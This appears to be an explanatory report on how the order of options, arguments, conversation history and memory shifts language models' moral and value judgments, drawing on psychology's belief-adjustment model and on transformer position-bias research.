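# Order and recency effects on value judgments in language model agents

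## What an order effect is and how it is detected

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by presenting the same material in a different order. Psychologists have documented such effects in people since the 1940s, and researchers now look for them in language models.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models many pairs of situations and asked which in each pair was morally worse. They numbered the situations 1 and 2 and asked for the number alone. In one pair, the first situation was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and the second was a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, ranked the squirrel as worse in one order and the bake sale as worse in the other. People had rated the squirrel as clearly worse, at 3.2 on a five-point scale of wrongness,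 compared with 1.9 for the bake sale.

Grok was not the only model whose choices depended on order. Wasson and colleagues built six sets of seven situations and used the choices of five models to derive each model's ranking of each set. In 26 of the 30 cases, swapping the order of the two situations in every pair changed the ranking, or changed the way in which the choices failed to form one. Because a ranking rests on 21 pairs and one reversed choice can be enough to alter it, this result shows that some dependence on order is common, not that 87% of the choices reversed. All five models answered with their reasoning switched off, so they could not write out any deliberation before choosing.

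In this report, a value judgment is a verdict on what is right, better or worth pursuing, which a model can state in words or show by choosing an action. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and often a memory. The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Persistent memory is text stored outside the model and loaded back into the context window in later sessions. A primacy effect means that earlier items carry more weight, and a recency effect means that later items do.

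### Four places where order enters

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed et al., 2026) includes a scenario that can illustrate the distinctions. A user asks an AI to write a resignation letter, effective immediately. The user has had a bad day at work, has little in savings and has no other job lined up, but insists that the decision is made. The AI can first discuss savings, health insurance and the job market with the user, or it can simply write the letter.

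In this case, the order of the options can vary if the prompt lists the two courses of action as A and B. The model then answers by choosing one of the reordered items, and swapping them usually changes their labels as well as their positions. The order of the arguments or evidence can also vary. For example, the prompt may mention the thin savings before or after the user's insistence. These facts bear on the choice but are not options the model can choose.

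The conversation is also an ordered input. An agent may have handled several other requests before this one, and its own earlier replies are part of what it reads. The last ordered input is the memory store, which might hold notes on what the user said about the job in March and again in June. Software often selects these entries as well as arranging them, so a change in order can come with a change in content.

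An order effect in one of these places need not appear in another, and even among printed options its direction varies. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on moral dilemmas and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored one printed position when the answers were "yes" and "no", and the opposite one when neutral labels replaced those words. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political-science replications, reports a lean towards the second-listed statement in one study and almost no lean in another, with the same model. If the direction can reverse when the labels change, a result about printed options is weak evidence about memories.

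Conversations need their own tests for the same reason. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on healthcare decisions, both in one continuous chat and with each question asked separately. In the continuous chat, an early rating of a patient's responsibility might affect a later decision about treatment, or a case about smoking might affect the next one about alcohol. Across 130 comparisons, the continuous chat neither created nor inflated the main patterns. This is reassuring about the presence of earlier cases, but the comparison removed those cases rather than reordering them, so it did not test whether their order matters.

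### Remembering an item and giving it weight

The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from research on human memory. The nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus named the serial-position effect, the tendency to recall the first and last items of a series best and the middle ones worst. Bennet Murdock published the classic measurement of it in 1962. He presented people with lists of ten to forty common English words, at one or two seconds a word, and asked them to write down as many as they could in any order, a task known as free recall. They were more likely to recall roughly the first four words (primacy) and roughly the last eight (recency) than the words in the middle.

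Psychologists usually explain the primacy effect by rehearsal. People rehearse the first word by itself, then the second along with the first, and so on, so the early words get more practice and are better retained in long-term memory. Slower presentation leaves more time for rehearsal and, as this account predicts, strengthens the primacy effect. The usual explanation for the recency effect is that the last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins. Fifteen to thirty seconds of a distracting task can remove their advantage. But when a distracting task follows every word on the list, the last words keep an advantage even though they should no longer be in short-term memory. Some psychologists therefore explain recency by how distinct the latest items are in time.

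Neither mechanism obviously applies to a language model. A model does not rehearse a list between items, and it can access every word in its context window, although models often use the middle of a long prompt poorly.

Measuring judgment is different from measuring recall. In 1946 Solomon Asch described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and to another group with the same six words in reverse order. The group given the good traits first formed the better impression. Six adjectives are easy to remember, so forgetting probably didn't cause the difference. The early words seem to have counted for more, or to have changed how people interpreted the later ones.

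Order can also affect a judgment without a matching effect on memory. A juror may be swayed by a witness, then forget the testimony but keep the verdict. An agent might list every consideration in its prompt correctly and still decide by the last one. When a question has only two options, neither is in the middle, where recall is weakest, so the recall curve gives no clear prediction about which one will be chosen.

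### Counterbalancing and the two numbers it yields

To detect an order effect, a tester has to separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content. The standard method is counterbalancing, which means presenting the same material in every relevant order, so two options require two prompts.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study that had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The study had not balanced which outcome came first. "Case 1" spared pets 6,278 times and humans only 2,039 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to people by about three to one. At least one real model answered almost as uniformly. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, one version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 of them.

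Suppose a tester shows a model 100 dilemmas, each with its two options in both orders, and collects 200 answers. The model picks the same option both times on 60 dilemmas, whichever option comes first on 30, and whichever comes second on 10. In the last two groups, the model's choice changes with the order, so the flip rate, the share of dilemmas on which this happens, is 40%.

The effect looks much milder when measured by the share of answers that go to the first-shown option. Each of the 60 stable dilemmas contributes one first pick, because the model chooses the same option in both orders and that option is shown first in one of them. The 30 dilemmas where the model picks the first-shown option both times contribute another 60, and the 10 where it picks the second-shown option both times contribute none. The total is 120 first picks out of 200 answers, or 60%.

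Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove how the two numbers fit together. Stable answers spread evenly over the positions, so only the flipping dilemmas can tilt the total. For two options, with F as the flip rate and s as the first position's share of the answers to flipping dilemmas, their result comes to

first-pick share = ½ + F × (s − ½).

In the example, s is 60 out of 80, or 0.75, so the share is ½ + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.60. A strong lean on a few dilemmas can therefore produce the same share as a mild lean on many. The table compares the example (model A) with two other invented models.

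| | Same option both times | First-shown twice | Second-shown twice | Flip rate | First-pick share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Model C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% |

A tester who reports only the first-pick share cannot tell A from B and will wrongly conclude that C is unbiased. Reporting only the flip rate makes A and C look the same, which hides the consistent, predictable direction of A's order effect. The same logic applies to longer lists, for which Ok and colleagues rotate the options until each has appeared in every position equally often.

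Two 2026 papers found order effects on individual items that barely showed in the totals. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a social bias test in which the model could answer or abstain. Using one fixed arrangement of the options misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items when only the position of the options changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models compare pairs of responses. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, as judge, the response shown first won on 17 of 29 questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position bias.

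Counterbalancing removes order bias from an average, but individual judgments can still change with the order. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different answers. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed the winner in nearly half of the decisive cases. For those two models, a score near 50% may reflect reversals that cancel out more than an even preference between the attributes.

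### Telling order from chance

A flip rate can also overstate the effect of order. Models usually draw each word at random from a set of likely continuations, so a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same.

If a model has no position bias and picks its preferred option with probability p on every run, its answers under the two orders will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. At p = 0.72, this flip rate is about 40%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this calculation to panels of AI judges and concludes that, for the two judges with flip rates below one half, swapping the order alone could not separate random noise from mild position bias.

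This kind of chance variation favors neither position, so it produces about as many double picks of the first position as of the second. Model C's flips in the table could all be noise. Model A's are unlikely to be, since a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. But chance could still explain ten of A's flips in each direction, which would leave order responsible for only 20 of the 40.

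Repeating runs in the same order shows how often a model's choice changes by chance. The order effect is how much more often the choice changes when the order is reversed. In *JEV versus LLMs*, replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while reversing the pairs changed the choice in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. Chance therefore seems to explain few of the changes seen under reversal.

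In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) ran workplace and value dilemmas many times with the options in each order. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 after the options were swapped. Each option therefore received half of the 40 answers, the same result a model with a balanced view would produce. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same option in 93% of its answers. Opus kept to one letter regardless of order on 11 of 18 dilemmas when run through a subscription command-line tool, and on 4 of 18 with reasoning enabled.

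Wasson and colleagues avoided the need for repeated sampling by reading the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output. These probabilities stay the same whenever the prompt does, so random sampling cannot explain the reversal over the squirrel and the bake sale. However, the method captures only the model's immediate answer.

Order effects are harder to separate from random variation in people, because nobody can reset a participant's memory between runs. The 1,649 Americans in the study by Mitic and colleagues saw every dilemma once in each order and made the same choice about 79% of the time. Both order effects and ordinary wavering contribute to the other 21%. Mitic and colleagues interpret these differing answers mostly as indifference, because participants spent nine seconds longer on those pairs.

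## The view from psychology: judgments are revised item by item

A person who hears a case piece by piece usually has an opinion before the last piece arrives. According to a long line of work in psychology, this is enough to produce order effects. The person revises their opinion after each new item, and the size of the revision depends on both the item and their current opinion. Someone who judges this way could remember everything, consider every item with equal care, and still reach a different verdict if the same items came in a different order.

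### Conflicting findings about first and last

In early experiments, information presented first influenced people's judgments more than information presented later. In 1925 Frederick Lund had college students read a document supporting one side of a controversial issue and then one supporting the other. The first document had more influence, and Lund proposed a law of primacy in persuasion. In 1946 Solomon Asch found the same effect in impressions of a person described by six adjectives.

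Asch believed that the early adjectives changed the meaning of the later ones. Readers who have just seen "intelligent" can take "stubborn" as firmness, while readers who started with "envious" are more likely to take it as a fault. The psychologist Norman Anderson offered a simpler explanation, in which readers pay less attention as the list goes on, so the later adjectives count for less but mean the same. The 2022 theory set out in *Sequential information processing in persuasion* agrees with Asch that an early argument affects how people interpret the next one, but adds that if the two plainly contradict each other, people may shift their interpretation of the second in the opposite direction.

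In 1950 Cromwell reported that arguments presented later had the greater effect, and subsequent studies of persuasion found both this pattern and primacy, so primacy is not a law. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suggested in 1959 that the direction depends on the time between the two sides and the time before the judgment. They varied both delays while presenting the two sides of a lawsuit. The second side had the advantage when it came a week after the first and people judged immediately, while the first side had the advantage when the sides came back to back and people judged a week later.

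Miller and Campbell explained this by forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. Right after the second message, the first has faded and the second is still fresh. A week later both have faded to a similar degree, so any advantage from being first can show. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* broadly fits this account, since people showed no order effect over a short timeframe and mainly recency over a long one. Other researchers attribute primacy to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that agrees with an existing opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* examines this explanation mathematically.

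Forgetting cannot explain an order effect among items that a person still remembers, so psychologists needed an account of how people combine the items.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which treats judgment as a series of corrections to a starting opinion. Its main equation is

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R].

White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, define the symbols as follows:

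- S_k is the strength of the belief after k items, from 0 to 1, and S_(k−1) is its strength just before the kth item.
- x_k is the kth item, and s(x_k) is the judge's own evaluation of it.
- R is the reference point against which the judge compares the item.
- w_k is the adjustment weight, from 0 to 1, which sets how far the item moves the belief.

The model has two versions, which differ in R. In the adding version, R is 0, so an item's sign determines whether it raises or lowers the belief, whatever the judge currently thinks. In the averaging version, R is the current belief, S_(k−1), so an item pulls the belief toward its own value. Hogarth and Einhorn proposed adding for tasks in which people evaluate a claim using evidence for and against it, and averaging for tasks in which they estimate a quantity.

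The model's most distinctive assumption is that the weight w_k depends on the belief held before the item, S_(k−1). For an item at or below the reference point, w_k = α × S_(k−1). For an item above it, w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)). The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and supporting evidence raises it less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

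In the resignation letter example from the previous section, suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 that the AI should write the letter at once. The user's insistence counts as +0.6 and their low savings as −0.6. With R = 0 and both sensitivities set to 1, the belief changes as follows.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insistence, then savings | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
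| Savings, then insistence | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The two items are equally strong, but the person ends up against writing the letter in one order and in favor of it in the other. The savings lower the belief by 0.48 when they come second, because the belief is then at 0.80, but by only 0.30 when they come first and the belief is at 0.50. The insistence also has a larger effect when it comes second, because the savings have already lowered the belief and left more room to raise it. The result is a recency effect, although the equation has no term for forgetting and none that favors later items.

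In general, if the positive item has strength p and the negative item strength n, the two final beliefs differ by α × β × p × n, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Halving both sensitivities, α and β, would cut it to 0.09. Two weak considerations of strength 0.1 would produce a gap of at most 0.01, which few experiments could detect.

In the adding version, order has no effect when both items point the same way. Items of +0.6 and +0.2 take a belief of 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) presents this prediction as important for auditors, who collect evidence piece by piece. In the averaging version, order can still matter. With the same starting belief and sensitivities, items with values of 0.9 and 0.6 leave the belief at 0.63 when the stronger comes first and at 0.71 when it comes last, even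 though either item alone would raise the starting belief.

Experiments support the central prediction about conflicting evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the items conflicted, and a larger one when their values were further apart. The effect persisted after training designed to help people understand the task, which suggests that confusion about what the experimenters wanted was not the only cause.

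Real judgments can closely match the contrast assumption. In a medical experiment described in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), 315 physicians estimated the probability that a patient had an infection. Knowing only the patient's complaint, they put it at 0.67. When the history and physical examination came first, the estimate rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after the laboratory results. When the laboratory results came first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after the history and examination.

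In the model, negative evidence reduces the current level of belief by a fixed fraction. The laboratory results, which were the negative evidence, reduced it by 34% when they came first and 35% when they came second. Positive evidence should close a fixed fraction of the gap between current belief and certainty, but here the results fit the model less well. The positive evidence closed 33% of the gap when it came first and 27% when it came second.

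Other equations can also produce recency. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the same evidence leads to the same final belief in any order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes a small departure from this rule that makes order matter, in which a person gives the existing belief too little weight at each step. The person discounts older evidence again with each update, so the newest evidence has the most influence.

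The 2012 paper on causal reasoning favors a different explanation, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory but makes no claim about physics in the brain. In this model, a person thinks about the history from one point of view and the laboratory results from another, and switching between them changes the belief. In a jury experiment with 291 people and eight combinations of order and strength of evidence, the model fitted the judgments better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of parameters. The recency in these data is well established, but the contrast assumption is only one way to explain it.

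### When the judge has to answer

Hogarth and Einhorn also tried to explain why some studies found primacy and others recency. Their predictions depend on whether people judge after each item or only once at the end, how complex the items are, and how many there are. They count a series of a dozen or fewer items as short.

| | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
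| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

The step-by-step column follows from the equation, as in the worked example. A person who judges only at the end can use the first item as the starting point and combine all the others into a single adjustment, which gives the first item extra weight. Combining complex items all at once strains memory, so people fall back on revising as they go, and recency returns. In a long series, people become less sensitive to each further item.

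The contrast between judging after each item and judging only at the end has good support. *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) reports tests of 80 children aged about six and nine. In one task they drew four cards from Santa's records, each showing whether a fictional child had been nice or naughty in a given month, and judged how good the child had been all year. When they judged after each card, the latest card had a strong influence. This recency effect was absent when they saw the same sequences and judged only at the end.

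This result counts against forgetting as the explanation. If the children had favored the last card because they had forgotten the earlier ones, they should have favored it at the end of the sequence too. Schlottmann concludes that the children kept a running average in one condition and relied on memory of the individual cards in the other. The recency effect was also partly temporary. The latest card influenced the children's judgments, but they also built up a stable opinion that reflected all the cards they had seen.

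Qiao and Lagnado (2025) found the same difference in adults. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, they gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence. Participants who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and at 0.48 when the defense came last. Participants who saw each side's evidence as a set and judged after each set showed no order effect.

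In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then gave a single judgment of the second side's evidence. Their final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defense last, a difference that chance could explain. The recency effect in the first experiment therefore seems to have required people to judge the later evidence piece by piece.

These results also raise a problem for Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts recency in complex tasks, such as a criminal case with eight pieces of evidence, even when people answer only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people build a coherent story from the evidence, and that the story depends little on which side spoke first.

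Their step-by-step participants also updated fairly well. The experimenters asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude, and the actual ratings roughly matched. If people combined the evidence about correctly, given their own estimates, and still showed recency, then order may have changed how strong each piece seemed to them. That is closer to Asch's explanation of his adjective results than to a mistake in combining evidence.

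Giving a judgment may also affect the next one. In earlier experiments by White and others, people saw two items of opposite appeal, such as smartphone advertisements, and rated either both or only the second. The order was the same in both conditions, but their rating of the second item was more extreme when they had also rated the first. For instance, they rated an unattractive advertisement lower after rating an attractive one than after only looking at it. White and colleagues found the same pattern in workplace opinion surveys, across four experiments with 868 people.

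The belief-adjustment model can reproduce this effect, but only under certain assumptions. In 2014, the same group concluded that the model predicted no difference between rating the first item and only looking at it. The 2020 version predicts a difference, after the researchers chose how the first judgment affects the second and how people who answer once combine the two items. A model this flexible is useful for describing order effects, but fitting one after the fact is weaker evidence for the model.

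The model's predictions about timing have a mixed record. In one study of sporting ability, viewers who judged a player after the whole video gave more weight to the early skills, as the model predicts for a single final judgment. Those who judged after every skill showed no order effect, although the model predicts a recency effect in this case. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, reports a meta-analysis that undermines key assumptions of the model. The chapter suggests that the direction of the order effect also depends on how much people rely on recall and whether they have to account for their conclusions.

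### Order effects in moral judgment

In most of these experiments, participants judged facts, such as whether a defendant was guilty. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, instead asked participants how much punishment people deserve. In their first experiment, they analyzed the answers of 37 French-speaking students, each of whom read 64 vignettes about everyday accidents and attempts to hurt someone.

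In one vignette, Steve puts a box of tin cans on a high shelf while Nathan works below. Steve thinks either that the shelf will hold or that it will break. It then either holds, or breaks and injures Nathan. This gives four cases: a neutral act, an accident, an attempted harm and an intentional harm. The students read either Steve's belief or the outcome first, then had four seconds to assign between 0 and 6 punishment tokens.

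Intention and outcome each had more weight when they came last. Acts with a harmful intention received 3.86 tokens when the intention came last and 3.74 when it came first. Acts with a harmless outcome received 1.69 tokens when the outcome came last and 1.86 when it came first. Intention explained 76% of the variation in ratings when it came last and 69% when it came first. Outcome explained 14% when it came last and 8% when it came first.

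These shifts are small. Order made a difference of 0.12 tokens for harmful intentions, while people gave 3.80 tokens on average when Steve meant harm and 0.89 when he did not. In both orders, intention affected how severely people judged much more than order did.

The shift was larger when the two pieces of information conflicted. For attempted harm, in which Steve expects the shelf to break but it holds, the students gave 3.31 tokens when they read the intention last and 3.02 when they read the harmless outcome last. For accidents, the difference was 0.18 tokens and fell just short of statistical significance. When intention and outcome agreed, order had no significant effect. The adding version predicts this pattern, because it produces a gap only when the items oppose each other.

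The timing of the judgments fits the model less well. The students judged each vignette once, at the end, and two short facts about a shelf hardly seem complex. Hogarth and Einhorn's table predicts primacy under these conditions, not recency. A defender of the model could call the vignettes complex because the students had so little time, but Qiao and Lagnado's much longer legal case produced no recency under a similar arrangement. The wording may also have contributed a little, because the two versions differed in tense as well as in order. Steve "thinks" the shelf will break when the intention comes first and "thought" it would break when the intention comes last.

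In a second experiment, Leloup and colleagues kept the intention first and varied the order of the questions. Sixty-two students rated how wrong the behavior was in one block of 32 vignettes and how much it deserved punishment in another. Those who rated wrongness first gave accidents a punishment rating of 1.59, compared with 2.36 from those who rated punishment first. Rating punishment first had no significant effect on ratings of wrongness.

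Leloup and colleagues explain this by what each question makes people think about. Wrongness depends mainly on intention, while punishment depends on both intention and outcome, which leaves more room for interpretation. Students who had spent 32 vignettes thinking about intention kept doing so when they rated punishment. Intention explained 54% of the variation in punishment ratings when students answered the punishment question first and 74% when they answered it second. Some trolley dilemmas show a similar one-way influence, where judging one case first changes the verdict on the other but not the reverse.

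The shift for accidents was 0.77 points on a scale from 0 to 6, about four times the 0.18-token shift that reordering the facts had produced on a token scale of the same length. The belief-adjustment equation does not readily explain this larger shift, since the students were judging new cases in a frame of mind left over from earlier ones, rather than revising a belief about one case. Leloup and colleagues had not expected two of their results. The earlier cases also influenced judgments of neutral acts, where intention and outcome do not conflict, and their influence was not significant for attempted harm, where intention and outcome do conflict.

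### What the view predicts for language models

If language models revise judgments this way, order should matter when the considerations in a prompt conflict, and matter more when those considerations are stronger. It should matter little when they all favor the same choice. A model that has to state a verdict after each argument should lean toward the latest argument more than a model that answers once. Experiments can test this by varying when the model is asked for its verdict. An agent that reads documents one at a time and notes a provisional conclusion after each is much like Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step jurors.

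The main reason for doubt is that a language model can reread its whole context. The equation reduces all the earlier items to a single number, S_(k−1), and the judge cannot go back and weigh them again. A language model that has read ten arguments still has the text of all ten when it answers, and does not have to reduce the first nine to one opinion before it reaches the tenth. The doubt is weaker for an agent that replaces old material with a summary, because the summary then plays the same role as S_(k−1).

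People can show order effects even when they are able to look back at earlier items. Leloup and colleagues left the earlier sentences of each vignette on the screen until the question appeared, and their students still gave more weight to the last sentence, though they had only five seconds to reread. Language models can also show order effects with everything in view. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had a language model estimate an unknown function and questioned it after each new observation. The model could reach different final states depending on the order of the observations, while a standard statistical method reached the same final state in every order.

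*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) suggests that this kind of updating does not fully explain order effects. The experiment placed one piece of evidence at different points among neutral filler. The evidence moved Qwen3's belief more when it came first, with or without written reasoning, and Claude Opus 5's more when it came later. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. In the adding version of the psychological model, a neutral item does not change belief, so with constant sensitivities a lone piece of evidence should have the same effect in any position. Nothing in the prompt opposed the evidence, so a contrast between opposing items cannot explain the differences in Qwen3 and Claude.

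## The view that model architecture favours the beginning and the end

A contrast between opposing arguments cannot explain why the position of a single piece of evidence mattered to some models, so another view is that the cause lies in how the models are built. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and several parts of that design treat a word differently depending on its position. In the strongest version of this view, a model favours certain positions before it has learned anything, so it will favour them whether it is looking up a phone number or comparing two moral arguments.

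The view owes much of its popularity to a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shape and was highest when the document came first or last. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the drop in the middle at more than 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. They then ran a 20-document version on newer models. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Most of the models still did better at the two ends than in the middle, but the differences were smaller than the one reported for GPT-3.5.

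### How a transformer handles order

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list. The model scores the other tokens by relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the tokens' information according to those weights. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines what the model writes next.

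Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the input. When a prompt contains two arguments, the mask lets the model use the first while processing the second, but not the reverse.

Causal masking weakens the objection that a model can reread everything before it answers, because no later word can change the model's representation of an earlier one. It also suggests how Asch's explanation of his adjective results could apply to a machine. When "intelligent" comes before "stubborn", it can affect the model's representation of "stubborn", but not the other way round.

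Attention compares tokens by content, so designers usually add a positional encoding to mark each token's position. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from two tokens' relevance score for every token of distance between them. A more common method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates parts of each token's list of numbers by an angle that grows with its position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. ALiBi always favors nearby tokens, and RoPE tends to as well, but less strongly.

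### Why the first tokens gain influence

In a simple example, a model processes a four-token prompt, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 becomes an even mix of tokens 1 and 2, token 3 an even mix of the first three, and token 4 an even mix of all four, each contributing 25%.

In the second layer, token 4 again takes a quarter from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures, and every mixture contains some of token 1. Its share of the result is

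¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48, or about 52%.

Token 4's original information is present only in its own mixture, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or about 6%. The table continues the calculation. Its last row adds residual connections, which are standard in transformers and carry a token's existing information past each layer. In that row, half the weight goes to the token's existing information and half to what attention brings in.

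| Share of the final token's information | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| After three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| After two layers, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The first token has an advantage, regardless of its content, because its information can reach the end by more routes than any other token's. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in networks made only of attention layers, every token's information converges exponentially on the first token as layers are added. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not stop it. The proof relies on attention weights being possibly very small but never exactly zero, so no route from the first token ever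 closes.

Real models do not collapse onto their first token, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged as an open problem. Residual connections offer an explanation. They preserve much of the final token's own information, which produces the U-shape in the last row of the table, with its lowest point at token 3.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated the strength of the residual connections in each layer of trained models and used these estimates to predict how much each input token influences the output. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than predictions from attention alone.

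The best evidence that the bias precedes any learning comes from untrained networks. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how sensitive its final state was to each position in a 2,048-token input. Sensitivity was highest at the beginning and end, with or without RoPE. This U-shape remained after training, with added spikes where one document ended and the next began. But Chowdhury measured sensitivity rather than accuracy, and training can evidently compensate for much of the difference, since GPT-5.2 loses only about two points.

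Huan and Yuan (2026) show in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone guarantee a U-shape. Whether one appears also depends on the network's learned parameters, the data and how the model reads out its answer.

Attention sinks may add to the advantage of early tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. In that case, the head usually puts most of its weight on the first token, which becomes the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which 46.7% of all attention went to the first token. With an added gate that lets a head output nothing, the share fell to 4.8%.

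A sink does not necessarily help the first argument in a prompt, because the first token is normally a marker with no meaning of its own. The evidence is mixed. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, a different paper from the one by Liu and colleagues, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. When they disrupted attention throughout the layers with strong sinks, the primacy effect disappeared, but recall in this task also fell across the whole list, so the loss of the sinks may not have been the only cause. Rizwan and colleagues found that sinks and position bias varied independently in four models of about a million parameters each. Results from models that small are weak evidence about commercial ones, and the gate that works in large models had no such effect in theirs.

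### Why recent tokens gain influence

Residual connections mainly protect the last token, which usually belongs to the question or to formatting rather than to the final argument. A wider recency effect needs another cause, such as a positional encoding that favors nearby tokens.

This preference competes with the advantage that early tokens gain over many layers. For a network with t layers and an ALiBi-style penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence peaks at a distance of about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens. With a penalty of 0.5, the peak is 37 tokens back for 24 layers and 74 for 48. Influence shifts toward recent text as the penalty grows and toward older text as layers are added. Because the formula gives a single peak, masking and distance decay without residual connections do not produce a U-shape.

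Training can teach a model to rely on recent words, because in most text they are especially useful for predicting the next one. Salvatore and colleagues tested this idea by changing what their models had to recall. In one task, free recall, the models reproduced nearly the whole list and tended to start from the beginning, as people do. In another, the models were cued to recall only the last one to seven items, and they showed a recency effect.

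When Salvatore and colleagues trained models on both tasks together, two versions of GPT-2 developed a U-shaped recall curve. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, still recalled nearly everything but began its answers from both ends of the list. The same architecture could produce primacy, recency or both, depending on what it was trained to do.

The primacy effect still depended on architecture. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the input in both directions, learned free recall without it, while an older kind of network that reads strictly from left to right showed it strongly. This fits the claim that one-way reading favors early items, although T5 differs from the other models in other ways too.

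Wu and colleagues also found that the U-shape depended on training. They trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favored earlier positions and no U-shape appeared. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with a positional encoding developed a U-shape, while a network with causal masking and no positional encoding learned only the bias toward the beginning. Chowdhury's untrained models show that a U-shaped sensitivity can exist without training data, but Wu's experiments suggest that the data largely determine whether that sensitivity affects the answers.

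### Is the bias unavoidable?

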